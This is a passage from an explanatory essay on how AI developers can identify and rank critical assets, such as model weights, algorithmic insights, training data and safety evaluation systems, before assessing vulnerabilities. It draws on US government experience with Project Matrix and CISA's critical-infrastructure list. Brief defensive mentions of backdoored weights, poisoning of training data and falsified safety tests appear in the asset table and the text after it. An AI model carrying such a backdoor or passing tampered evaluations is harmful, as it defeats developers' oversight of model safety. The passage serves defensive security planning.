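# Identifying and protecting an AI developer's critical assets before assessing vulnerabilities

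## What it means to put assets before vulnerabilities

In asset-first security planning, an organisation identifies and ranks what it must protect, and decides how strongly to protect it, before searching in detail for weaknesses. This approach predates modern AI. *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Moteff, 2007), a study for the research service of the US Congress, found much the same order in the security methods of the electric power, port, and oil and gas sectors. A company that trains advanced AI models can also work in this order, although some of its assets are unusual, such as files of numbers that a thief can copy without removing anything and research ideas short enough to pass on in conversation.

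An asset is anything of value to an organisation or to others that someone could steal, corrupt, disable or misuse. Data, software, hardware, knowledge and people all count. Many of the methods Moteff reviewed start with as broad a set of assets as is reasonable and narrow it afterwards.

The assets left after this narrowing are the critical ones, whose loss, theft, corruption or misuse would do severe harm to the organisation or to others. Criticality therefore depends on consequence, the harm that follows from losing the asset, whatever the cause. The initial damage can be a poor guide to the total harm. Moteff points out that a large disruption may cost little in total if the asset can be replaced quickly and cheaply, while a small one can become very expensive if nobody can rebuild the lost capability. Losses can also spread, as when a power failure interrupts the supply of drinking water.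 Planners usually grade criticality as high, medium or low, and several methods require explicit criteria for each grade. Under the electricity sector's method, for instance, an asset might be highly critical if its loss would require an immediate response from the board of directors or could kill people outside the site.

### What an AI developer has to lose

Four kinds of asset come up constantly in AI security. The first is model weights. Current AI models are networks of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, International AI Safety Report, 2026). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. If a hypothetical company's unreleased model has 1 trillion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, the whole model takes up 2 terabytes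 and fits on a portable drive.

The weights in that file are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such weights must pay for the chips, gather the data and master the techniques, whereas a thief who copies them needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which RAND thought the thief might infer from the weights.

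A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during or after training. Engineers save checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the final model.

Training compute means the chips, networks, buildings, power and control software that a developer uses to train models. The invented company has 100,000 accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, and each costs $2.50 an hour. The cluster costs $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day, whether or not it is doing useful work.

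Algorithmic insights are techniques or pieces of design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) includes in the term ways of designing a model, refining it after its first training, and running it more cheaply. Such techniques helped halve the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

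Security specialists divide the ways of losing an asset into three: loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability.

- Confidentiality is secrecy. An outsider who copies the weights breaches it, even though the developer still has its own copy and may notice nothing. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.
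- Integrity is correctness. Bengio and colleagues describe tampering, in which someone secretly interferes with a system's development, for example by inserting hidden code that later gives an unauthorised person control. The model still exists and still runs, but its owner can no longer trust it.
- Availability is access when needed. An attacker who shuts down the invented company's cluster for a day steals nothing and still costs it $6 million in idle machinery, besides the delay.

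The two RAND studies explicitly focus on confidentiality. A developer that based its asset list on their scope would be well informed about theft but much less so about sabotage.

### From assets to measures in five steps

A threat is anything that could cause loss or damage to an asset. When the threat is a person or group, planners judge both intention and capability. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights and employs skilled hackers has both. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, site, process or person's role that an attacker could use, such as an account that lets one engineer copy the complete weight file without a colleague's approval. If a spy takes over that account, the consequence might be a hostile government running the model with no restrictions. Risk combines the probability of such a harm with its severity.

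Official documents have used these words loosely. Moteff noticed that the 9/11 Commission, in three consecutive paragraphs, said federal aid should be based on "risks and vulnerabilities", then "threats and vulnerabilities", then vulnerabilities alone. The choice of word changes who gets the money, since a flimsy warehouse full of old furniture is highly vulnerable but carries almost no risk.

With the terms fixed, the usual sequence runs as follows. Moteff lists the last step as two.

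1. Identify the assets, and which of them are most critical.
2. Identify and characterise the threats: who might attack, why, with what skills and by what methods.
3. Assess how vulnerable the critical assets are to those particular threats.
4. Determine the risk, meaning the expected consequences of specific attacks on specific assets.
5. Find measures that would reduce the risk, and rank them.

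The third step covers existing defences as well as weaknesses. In the oil industry's version, the assessor works out how an adversary would attack an asset, judges how reliably the present defences would deter, detect or delay that attack, and then rates the vulnerability. At the fifth step, planners can act on any part of the risk. For an AI developer, requiring two people to approve any copying of weights reduces a vulnerability, and keeping a spare checkpoint at another site reduces the consequence of sabotage. Most methods rank measures by what they achieve for their cost, which often favours measures that protect several assets.

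Putting assets first saves labour because later steps pair each asset with every kind of attack. The US Coast Guard considered 12 ways of attacking 50 kinds of port target, which gave its panel of experts 600 scenarios to judge. Moteff (2004), in the first edition of the same study, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had listed 33,000 infrastructure assets and judged 1,700 of them critical. Twelve attacks on each would make 396,000 scenarios for the full list, but 20,400 for the critical assets alone.

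In practice the steps overlap. An easy target may attract attackers, so an assessor's findings at step three can change the answer at step two. Many of the methods end with an instruction to repeat the analysis regularly.

### Risk as likelihood times consequence

The simplest way to put a number on risk is to multiply the chance of a loss by its size:

expected loss = likelihood × consequence

Moteff gives the example of a government building. There is a 50% chance that an adversary attacks it, a 75% chance that the attack uses a truck bomb, and a 30% chance that the bomb brings the building down. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance that a truck bomb destroys the building. If a successful attack would kill 500 people and destroy $300 million of property, the expected loss is 56 deaths and $33.8 million. The 56 is an average over possible outcomes, and a successful attack would still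 kill about 500. Officials who plan for 500 deaths are being risk averse, which Moteff regards as a legitimate policy. He also warns that multiplying the probabilities treats the uncertainties as independent, which in many cases they are not.

The same arithmetic shows the problem with ranking security work by the number of flaws. Suppose the invented company runs a public website and a weight store, the system that holds its model.

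| | Public website | Weight store |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 100 | 5 |
| Chance of a serious loss in a year | 50% | 2% |
| Size of the loss | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $50,000 | $20 million |

The website has twenty times as many flaws as the weight store, but the weight store ranks first by expected loss, which is four hundred times as large. The 2% chance of losing the weights is a guess, but the weight store would still rank first unless the true chance were below one in 20,000 a year. On these numbers, it is worth spending at most $50,000 a year to prevent website losses, whereas a measure that halved the chance of losing the weights would be worth $10 million a year.

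A weakness of this comparison is that it treats the two systems as separate. A company needs to know how its assets connect to rank them well. If one in every hundred successful attacks on the website also opened a path to the weights, the website would carry an additional expected loss of $5 million a year, a hundred times the expected loss from the website alone. Its flaws would then deserve far more attention than they would based on the table.

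### Starting from flaws or from attackers

Many security teams start with known flaws rather than assets. They run scanning software or commission penetration tests, in which authorised people or AI systems simulate an attack to find weaknesses, and they fix the worst results first. This produces improvements within days, and there is a reasonable case for making basic repairs before ranking assets. But a list of flaws does not show what an attacker would gain by using each one. The same flaw can get the same severity score in the canteen's booking system as in the system that stores the model weights.

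A team can also ask who might attack and what they are able to do, but the answers are useful only once it has chosen an asset and a kind of loss to prevent. A spy who wants to copy a model and a saboteur who wants to stop its training call for different defences. In RAND's study of model weights, the researchers settled on one asset and one kind of loss, the theft of weights, before they considered attackers. They then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, compiled the possible routes to the weights, and estimated with experts' help which class could use which route. The five security levels that RAND recommends correspond to those classes.

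The argument for identifying assets first is that an organisation that knows its critical assets will direct its limited money and expertise better than one that does not. The example of the website and the weight store makes this plausible but cannot prove it, because it assumes the company already knows where its weights are and roughly how much harm losing them would cause, which a company would have to work to find out.

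Identifying critical assets can be slow, and the results can be wrong. By January 2006 the Department of Homeland Security's database of assets had grown to more than 77,000 entries. Critics complained that thousands of them had no national importance, and the department's inspector general thought the database also omitted assets that many people would consider nationally significant. The department replied that the database was an inventory from which to pick critical assets, which is a fair description of the first step. Still, in the 2005 fiscal year, vulnerability assessments had covered only 14% of the sites the department called high priority.

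A company's asset list can also be self-serving. Companies naturally rank assets by how much the loss would hurt them, but the theft of a dangerous model might hurt strangers far more than shareholders. RAND warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have effects well beyond its organisation, and argued that policymakers need to be able to engage with companies on how they manage such risks. Convenience can also shape the list. RAND picked weights partly because they are easier to secure than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise. That is a sensible way to limit a study, but a company that chose its assets the same way would leave out whatever it found hardest to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that each organisation will decide for itself which of its insights, if any, are sensitive.

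## What happened when governments listed critical assets first

The US federal government has tried to identify its critical assets before assessing their weaknesses since May 1998, when President Bill Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63. The directive made every department and agency responsible for protecting its own critical infrastructure, including computer systems and physical assets such as buildings. Each agency had to determine its "minimum essential infrastructure", assess its vulnerabilities, and write a plan for fixing them, with dates, responsibilities and funding. It also had to analyse how much it depended on other parts of government.

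Agencies had only 180 days to write a protection plan and two years to carry it out. By the end of 2000, the government as a whole was supposed to have an initial ability to protect critical infrastructure from deliberate attack, and a better one by 2003.

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), later reviewed four agencies' progress. Its report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003), covers the Departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). All four had appointed the required officials and written their first plans. But more than four years after the directive, none had finished identifying its critical assets and what those assets depended on.

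Some of the early trouble came from the ambiguity of the word "critical". In October 1998, a month before the first plans were due, the Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office, a small coordinating office in the Commerce Department, published guidance that agencies did not find very helpful. Several could not tell whether to list assets that mattered to their own work or to the country, and they planned to protect hundreds that were essential to the agency but not necessarily to the nation. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it lists assets before deciding whose losses count.

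### How Project Matrix worked

In March 2000 the assurance office began offering agencies a stricter method called Project Matrix. It defined critical assets as those whose loss would threaten the nation's survival, seriously harm the country at large, affect large parts of the population, and need a remedy within 72 hours. An asset could be a computer network, a building, a satellite or a team of people.

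In Step 1, a team from the assurance office read the agency's documents, interviewed its programme managers and listed all the agency's assets. The team then removed those that did not support national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Managers answered questions about each remaining asset, and the office scored their answers. Assets that scored above a threshold became the agency's critical assets, subject to further discussion.

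Steps 2 and 3 traced what each critical asset relied on. When the method was new, Dorobek's *Project Matrix identifies how systems interact* described step 2 as an analysis of the agency's major nodes and networks (the points and connections through which its essential work passes) and step 3 as an in-depth study of dependencies. GAO later described step 2 as a search for other federal systems that an agency's assets needed to operate, and step 3 as a search for private infrastructure they needed and for places where a single failure could stop them working.

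| Step | Work | Cost to the agency (2000 estimate) | Assurance office's own staff time (2003 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the critical assets | $25,000 to $125,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 2 | Find the nodes, networks and federal systems each asset relies on | $40,000 per asset | 750 hours per asset |
| 3 | Analyse each asset's remaining dependencies, including private ones | $65,000 per asset | 250 hours per asset |

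Hilary Lombardo, the policy analyst who gave the cost estimates, expected the whole process to take 18 months to two years and warned that heavier use of contractors would raise the price. At his rates, an agency with 18 critical assets would spend at most $125,000 on step 1 and $1.89 million on steps 2 and 3. Mapping dependencies accounted for more than 90% of the expected cost.

None of this money paid for finding weaknesses. "We're not identifying the vulnerabilities," John Tritak, the director of the assurance office, told Dorobek. The agencies had to assess those themselves. Project Matrix therefore came close to testing the asset-first order on its own, and its early reviews were good. The Commerce Department's chief information officer said a prototype had helped officials find critical systems they had previously overlooked. That is what an inventory should do, although he was not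 a neutral source, since his department housed the assurance office.

### Short lists and slow mapping

The four agencies that GAO audited did manage to produce short lists.

| Agency | All assets | Candidates | Tentative critical assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2,500 | 88 | 14 |
| Health and Human Services | 900 | 97 | 18 |
| EPA | 350 | 27 | 18 |
| Commerce | 231 | 42 | 10 (estimate) |

Together they cut their lists from 3,981 assets to about 60, or 1.5%. GAO did not check whether these were the right 60. All the lists were provisional, even at Health and Human Services, which had completed step 1 in December 2000 but reopened it after the September 2001 terrorist attacks.

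Progress slowed once agencies began to trace dependencies. Only Health and Human Services and Energy had started step 2, and only for a few assets. No agency had started step 3. An official at Health and Human Services said step 2 had taken six to seven months for a single asset. At that speed, the department would need nine to ten and a half years to analyse its 18 assets one at a time, though it had hired a contractor to analyse them all and could presumably run several analyses at once. Energy expected to spend 700 staff hours and $100,000 on contractors to complete step 2 for one asset. The contractors alone would cost two and a half times what Lombardo had estimated for the whole step, and Energy's officials doubted they would have the money.

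The mapping was slow partly because some assets depended on other organisations. Some of Energy's critical assets ran on electricity from dams belonging to the Bureau of Reclamation, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Tennessee Valley Authority. None of the three had been through a Project Matrix review, so Energy could not look up whether they considered the dams critical or how well they protected them.

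According to Nextgov's *Cyber weaknesses take the national spotlight*, the White House budget office made Project Matrix compulsory for the largest agencies in late 2001. The previous administration had only encouraged them to use it. The budget office set no deadline for finishing, and several federal security experts worried that the assurance office was too small to assess all the agencies. By July 2002, 18 of the 31 targeted agencies had begun, but only five had completed step 1 and only five had begun step 2. The assurance office aimed to complete 24 agencies by the end of the 2004 fiscal year and the other seven in 2005, but had not told the agencies about these targets. Nobody had estimated the total cost.

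### Assessments of buildings rather than assets

The agencies began looking for vulnerabilities before their lists of critical assets were complete. The figures in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* run to December 2002 and exclude the Department of Commerce, which had not yet settled on its critical assets. Assets needed an assessment of their computer systems, a physical assessment, or both.

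| | Health and Human Services | Energy | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber assessments done | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Physical assessments done | 10 of 11 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 18 |
| Critical assets in continuity plans | 9 of 18 | 2 of 14 | 18 of 18 |

The first two rows overstate what the agencies had achieved. Of the 50 completed assessments, 14 were at least two years old and so predated the attacks of September 2001. Energy had done its older assessments before it knew which assets were critical. Some physical assessments covered a whole building, and GAO could not tell whether the assessors had considered the critical asset inside it. EPA and Energy had also listed teams of people as critical assets and said they needed guidance on how to assess a team's vulnerability.

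This is some of the better evidence for identifying critical assets first. An assessor who does not know that a room contains a critical laboratory will probably inspect it like any other room. GAO still recommended that the agencies conduct or update vulnerability assessments while they identified assets and dependencies, and the evidence does not justify leaving every vulnerability alone until the list is finished.

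The third row concerns recovery. The directive required agencies to restore critical assets rapidly. Agencies keep continuity plans, which set out how they will keep performing essential functions after a disruption. Only 29 of the 50 critical assets appeared in such a plan, and 13 of those were in plans more than two years old. Energy had plans to restore two of the 14 assets it had listed as critical to the nation.

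A list also did little good if the people guarding an asset never saw it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which acts as the government's landlord, protected many of the buildings that agencies used. Its officials said they knew a building held a critical asset only if the agency told them. In at least one case, Health and Human Services had not told them. GSA officials agreed that knowing could change the level of security they provided. Agencies had good reason to keep their lists secret, since attackers could use them to choose targets, but they needed to share the relevant entries with whoever protected the buildings.

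### Asking for money without an assessment

Several agencies also struggled to get funding. For the 2001 fiscal year, Commerce asked for $79 million to assess vulnerabilities, reduce them and train staff. According to its officials, the White House budget office refused because the request was not based on completed vulnerability assessments and detailed repair plans. The following year, Commerce's operating units asked for money to do those assessments, intending to request money for repairs a year later. This time the department itself refused, because the budget office's guidance allowed requests only for current levels of service.

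| Agency | Amount refused | Fiscal year | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | $79 million | 2001 | No completed assessments or detailed repair plans |
| EPA | $5 million | 2001 | None |
| Energy | $16 million | 2002 | The department was revising its description of the threat |

These refusals did not reflect a general shortage of money. Spending on critical infrastructure protection at the four agencies rose from $162.8 million in 2001 to $307.8 million in 2002, largely because of an emergency appropriation after the September attacks. EPA got $119 million of that to protect its own buildings and help water utilities assess their vulnerabilities. Yet EPA's work on Project Matrix had stalled in February 2001 for lack of funds. At Lombardo's rates, the full process for EPA's 18 assets would have cost about $2 million.

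At least some agencies did finish their lists. According to later status notes on GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003), EPA completed its list of 19 assets in February 2004 and a full analysis of their dependencies in September 2005, more than seven years after the directive. Energy updated its list in June 2004 and reported contingency plans for all its critical systems by September 2005. Health and Human Services did not answer GAO's request for an update.

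EPA's later record suggests that using a list of critical assets can be harder than making one. In 2002, EPA was the only agency to report that all its critical assets were in its continuity plans. But when GAO reviewed the plan EPA had updated in December 2005, it found that the plan mentioned none of the assets covered by the dependency analysis. One office had produced the analysis, as the directive called for, but the staff in another office who wrote the continuity plan had apparently not used it.

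### A national list with grants attached

While agencies listed their own critical assets, the Department of Homeland Security was trying to list those of the whole country. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that department officials had judged 1,700 assets critical and planned to assess the vulnerability of each. In 2006 the department began the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, and a 2007 law required it to keep a single prioritised list of assets and systems whose destruction or disruption would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now maintains this list.

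States nominate assets and CISA decides which to accept. The criteria cover four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and damage to national security. To reach Level 1, the higher of two grades, an asset must meet the thresholds for at least two of the four. The effects of losing it would be comparable to those of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of September 2001. In May 2021 the list had 88 Level 1 assets and 1,316 Level 2 assets.

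By 2013 the department had changed the list to depend entirely on consequences, regardless of how likely or easy an attack might be. That makes it a national version of the first step in asset-first planning. Few of the people it was meant to help thought highly of it. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), GAO interviewed 12 of CISA's regional advisers and other federal, state and industry officials. According to the report's summary, nine of the 12 advisers and all ten of the infrastructure stakeholders it counted doubted the list. According to the full text, all 12 advisers questioned its accuracy and relevance. Only four of the officials interviewed reported using it for protection. GAO did not claim that these small samples were representative, but people in very different jobs made similar complaints.

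Water sector officials said the list was no use in preparing for a major hurricane in 2017, because it could include a large hospital but omit the water system the hospital depended on. If the storm knocked out the water, the hospital would have to evacuate. As a result, the water sector generally disregarded the list.

A related complaint was that the criteria dealt with one asset, or one connected group, at a time. CISA officials gave the example of a large electrical transformer with an exploitable flaw. Losing that transformer might not have severe consequences, so it would not meet the criteria, but an attacker who used the same flaw against many transformers at once could cause a regional or national emergency. Of the 25 stakeholders who discussed threats, 20 named cyberattacks among the most prevalent, and these often hit many places over a period of time. The department had already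 seen a similar problem with physical damage in 2008, when Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and interrupted the supply of certain petrochemicals across the country. After that, it began to list clusters of assets as well as single ones.

Someone who ranks assets one by one before looking at vulnerabilities will not see that a hundred unremarkable machines share the same flaw. For example, an AI developer might have thousands of identical servers, none critical alone, all running the same control software. Listing the software as an asset would solve that case. In general, though, a planner may only discover that a group of machines is critical after an assessor finds what they have in common, which is a good reason to revise the list after each assessment.

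The consequence estimates were also questionable. One CISA adviser called them "a total guess" and said headquarters had allowed two weeks to validate dozens of entries. CISA replied that regional staff only had to confirm that assets were operating under the same conditions as when they were added to the list. Some states said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

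### What the grants did to the list

From fiscal 2017 to 2021, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent new nominations or corrections in any year. States nominated 421 assets between fiscal 2018 and May 2021, but the list grew by only 38, mainly because CISA rejected nominations for technical reasons such as missing evidence of economic loss. A senior CISA official said the programme was no longer finding important infrastructure that the government did not already know about. The list may have been nearly complete by then, but CISA rejected so many nominations over paperwork that it is hard to be sure.

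The states that did take part had a financial motive. The Federal Emergency Management Agency counts listed assets when it calculates each state's terrorism risk, and uses that score to help allocate homeland security grants. CISA officials told GAO that states therefore often nominated borderline assets. While reviewing nominations, CISA staff also found assets that were no longer operating, a fact state officials had not pointed out.

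The grant incentive to nominate assets was limited. The list accounted for roughly 10% of the formula for the main state grant programme, and minimum payments set by law limited how much the risk scores could affect each state's grant. The emergency agency's officials also said that the number of listed assets did not correlate strongly with the scores. But nominating assets was one of the few things a state could do to change its ranking. The emergency agency wanted a better measure of infrastructure risk, while CISA felt unable to change the list much, partly because the grant formula used it and partly because the law required it.

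The programme had some successes. When a hurricane approaches, CISA staff search the list for assets in its path and send the results to regional colleagues, who can then monitor those assets. This works because the threat and its location are already known, so staff need the list only for the consequences of losing each asset. CISA officials also said that the department learned from the programme what would happen if particular assets failed, and that its partners picked up the habit of ranking assets.

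### From assets to functions

In 2019, CISA published a set of 55 National Critical Functions, which are services such as supplying water, distributing electricity and providing medical care. Analysts start with a function and work down to the particular assets it depends on, including ones that would look unimportant on their own. For example, supplying water requires public water systems, which require treatment plants. In principle, this method would identify the water system that a hospital depends on.

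CISA used the functions to analyse the effects of COVID-19, and again in May 2021 after a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the southeastern United States. Its staff worked out that storage tanks on the Gulf Coast would fill up and force refineries to slow down, while reserves on the East Coast ran low and fuel trucks became scarce. A list of critical pipelines would have included the Colonial Pipeline but not these knock-on effects.

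However, the functions did not give planners the order of priority they had wanted from a list. Two of CISA's regional advisers complained that the 55 functions were not ranked, so all were equally critical. Seven of the 25 stakeholders GAO interviewed knew about the new approach and liked it. Most of the others were unaware of it, uninvolved, or unsure what it was for, and CISA had no available written plan setting out the approach's goals. CISA said that people with local responsibilities were the least likely to know the functions, which were meant for analysing national risks.

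CISA has also kept the asset list. According to the status notes on GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), by March 2024 CISA had reviewed the list's thresholds and decided not to change them. Its guidance for the 2025 fiscal year lets states nominate assets using cyberattack scenarios, which addresses one of the criticisms. It also contacted states that had stopped sending updates. In June 2024 the functions still had no written goals, and officials said they would begin documenting them alongside a national plan due in April 2025.

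An AI developer could use both approaches. Starting from functions such as training a model, storing it and serving it to customers helps it find assets, because an engineer asked what training needs will mention the scheduling software and the cooling plant. The developer would still have to rank the assets it found.

### When listing an asset brings duties

In 2015, the year the government disclosed that hackers had stolen millions of personnel records, federal civilian agencies again had to list their own most important assets. These "high value assets" were information and computer systems whose loss or corruption would seriously damage the agencies' work or the country. In 2018, Homeland Security ordered the agencies to submit their lists, let assessors examine selected systems, and fix serious weaknesses promptly or explain how they would fix them. Project Matrix had never set such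 deadlines for the work that followed listing.

Attaching deadlines and duties to a list makes it more useful, but also gives people a reason to leave things off it. In the electricity industry, for example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the power grid. One standard, CIP-002, originally required each company to identify its critical assets using its own method, and then to identify the computer systems essential to those assets. Most of the other cybersecurity standards applied only to these systems, so a company that listed no critical assets avoided most of the requirements.

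In April 2009 Michael Assante, the corporation's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey of the results. Most of the companies that responded had not named a single critical asset. Some were probably right, since a small utility may own nothing whose failure would disturb the wider grid. But many owners of power stations had also named nothing, and this worried Assante. He urged companies to start by assuming their assets were critical and then rule out those that weren't, instead of adding assets one at a time. He also asked them to consider an attacker who misused many devices at once. CISA officials later described much the same problem with transformers.

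After trying persuasion, the corporation replaced the companies' own methods for identifying critical assets with fixed thresholds, based on facts such as a power station's output or a transmission line's voltage. A later version of the standards sorted computer systems into high, medium and low impact and set some requirements even for the lowest group, so companies could no longer avoid all obligations by declaring that they owned nothing critical.

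Fixed thresholds are easier to audit than a company's judgement, because an inspector can check a power station's output. They are also cruder, because a plant just below the threshold that supplies a region with few alternatives may matter more than one just above it. Owners also have some reason to stay below the threshold. Fixed thresholds suit assets whose importance depends mostly on something measurable.

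The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Homeland Security began in 2007, divided the work differently. A site that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to declare it. The department then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers. The site assessed its vulnerabilities and wrote a security plan only after the department had assigned its tier. The department reviewed the plan, and inspectors checked it.

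The regulator still depended on owners to declare their assets. A fertiliser company in West, Texas, whose plant exploded in 2013, had not declared its large stock of ammonium nitrate to the department. Having the regulator rate assets removes the owner's temptation to rate them too low, but an owner can still fail to declare one, through ignorance or otherwise. One way to find undeclared sites is to check declarations against independent records, such as those of suppliers and other regulators.

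In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse. Homeland Security could still offer voluntary help, but it could no longer inspect sites or enforce their security plans. New sites no longer had to declare their chemicals and existing ones no longer had to report changes, so the government's information about where the risks lay began to go out of date. Proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure would raise the same questions about who makes the list and who keeps it current.

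### Applying the record to a company

Unlike these agencies, a private company can set its own budget, and most of its critical assets have one owner, so it should be able to work faster. It also needs to, because if a developer releases new models every few months, many of the systems it lists will be obsolete by the end of a seven-year exercise. When the assurance office streamlined Project Matrix, its deputy director estimated that the new step 1 would take an agency 8 to 12 weeks. Although this was only a forecast, it is a reasonable deadline for a company's first list.

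The number of assets on that list matters because mapping each one's dependencies takes so long. Suppose the invented AI company has ten critical assets, and each takes the 700 staff hours and $100,000 of outside help that Energy expected for step 2. The company would need 7,000 staff hours, or three and a half people working for a year, and $1 million for contractors. If staff time costs $200 an hour, the total is $2.4 million, less than the cost of running the company's training cluster for ten hours. Mapping 100 assets would cost only $24 million, but it would occupy 35 people who understand the systems well for a year, so the company would probably run out of skilled staff before it ran out of money.

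Skipping the mapping to save their time would be a mistake. A short list is safe only if someone has worked out what the listed assets rely on. Otherwise, planners will protect the hospital but overlook its water supply. If a company cannot map everything, it would do better to map five assets thoroughly than to list fifty and map none. It should also set aside money for assessments and repairs before the results come in, or its security team may end up where Commerce did.

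People inside a company have motives much like those of the utilities and the states. A team will be tempted to call its system unimportant if listing it means extra approvals and slower work, and to call everything critical if listing brings budget and staff. Project Matrix dealt with this by having managers describe their assets and an outside office score them, while the electricity standards used fixed thresholds. A developer could combine the two. For example, it could treat any system holding a complete copy of an unreleased model's weights as critical, whatever the system's owner thinks, and have the security team search for such copies instead of relying on teams to declare them.

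## Deciding which of an AI developer's assets are critical

Once an AI developer has decided whose losses count, it can choose its critical assets. Several organisations have published lists of what an AI company should protect, which the developer can use as a starting point. These lists overlap a good deal but give little guidance on which assets matter most.

### What the published lists contain

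RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a guide to AI security, lists four things to protect before anyone starts building an AI system: algorithms, compute, data and human talent. "Human talent" means everyone with privileged access, whose decisions directly affect security. Model weights have no heading, perhaps because the list covers the design phase, before any weights exist. They are mentioned only in passing, in a rule about old hardware from which a thief might recover them. A developer using the four headings as a checklist would have to add its finished models.

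*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), draws a wider boundary because ARI wants the government to designate the whole AI industry as critical infrastructure. It divides the industry into four parts. The "brains" are model designs, weights, specialised software, and the systems for training and testing models. The "brawn" is data centres and their hardware. The "building blocks" are chip design and manufacturing, and "benefit delivery" covers the platforms that serve models to customers. A typical developer owns most of the brains and rents or owns some of the brawn, but buys its chips from others. It cannot protect chip factories itself, so it should treat them as something its assets depend on.

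The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they connect and depend on one another, but does not sort them into fixed categories. It says organisations must also be able to track their assets, check that they are authentic and control different versions. Developers must give "proportionate protections" to training data or weights that could be confidential. To judge what is proportionate, a developer needs some idea of how much harm a loss would do, but the code provides no method of ranking assets.

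In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI adopted a standard that builds on the UK code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Like the code, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, and the fifth is to identify, track and protect assets. Its glossary defines "prompt" and "guardrails" but not "asset". Both documents put evaluating threats third, before the asset inventory, but the numbering follows a system's life from design to disposal, so a company could still make its inventory first.

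### What losing each asset would mean

The table below combines these lists and adds a few assets that can be overlooked under the lists' broad headings. It separates the three kinds of loss because the worst kind varies by asset.

| Asset | If someone copies it | If someone corrupts it | If the company cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | The thief can run and alter the model indefinitely | A hidden backdoor reaches everyone who uses the model | Engineers restore a spare checkpoint |
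| Algorithmic insights | Rivals improve their own future models | Researchers build on false results | Staff reconstruct the work from notes and memory |
| Training data | Rivals get material the company paid to license or prepare | The next model learns whatever an attacker planted | Training waits while the company replaces the data |
| Customer data | Outsiders read private material | Customers act on false records | Customers' own services may stop |
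| Training compute | Attackers learn how the cluster works | Attackers spoil training runs or reach weights in use | Expensive machines stand idle |
| Source code | Attackers learn techniques and find flaws | Malicious code spreads to the company and its customers | Engineers restore it from other copies |
| Safety and evaluation systems | Attackers learn how to get past the filters and tests | A dangerous model passes its tests | The release waits, or goes ahead untested |
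| Signing keys and administrator accounts | Attackers can pose as the company or its staff | Attackers substitute their own keys and permissions | Staff cannot get into their own systems |
| Key staff | Knowledge leaves through recruitment, bribery or careless talk | An employee secretly works for someone else | Nobody left can run or repair a system |

Corruption is often a greater danger to training data than theft. Developers collect much of this data from public websites or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others, so much of it was never secret. But anyone who can edit a public page can try to poison the data by planting material that changes how the finished model behaves. The UK government expects developers to discover such poisoning after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where they obtained public data, and recommends recording at least each source's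 address and the date of collection. If someone later reports that a site was poisoned, the developer can check whether its model was trained on data from that site. Theft matters more for data the company made itself, such as human ratings of a model's answers, because rivals cannot download it.

Source code also needs protection against tampering. ARI recounts that in July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. Users who installed that version trusted Amazon to supply genuine software, and stealing the code would have done them much less immediate harm than the malicious instructions could have.

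Safety and evaluation systems are easy to overlook because they earn no revenue. They include the tests a developer runs to check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. If an attacker falsifies the results, the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. The harm depends on what the model can do, so the tests for a developer's most capable model should be rated about as critical as the model itself.

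A signing key is a secret number that a developer uses to mark its files, so that recipients can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them. Like an administrator account, it is valuable only for what it gives access to. A simple rule is to rank each key and account as highly as the most valuable asset it can be used to open or sign.

Staff can be critical for what they know or for what their access lets them do. RAND's definition of human talent covers only access. It would include a junior engineer who administers the storage of model weights, but could miss a senior researcher who knows how the company trains its models and has few system permissions. A list of roles that covers both kinds of staff is more useful than a list of names because it stays accurate when people change jobs.

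### The case for starting with weights

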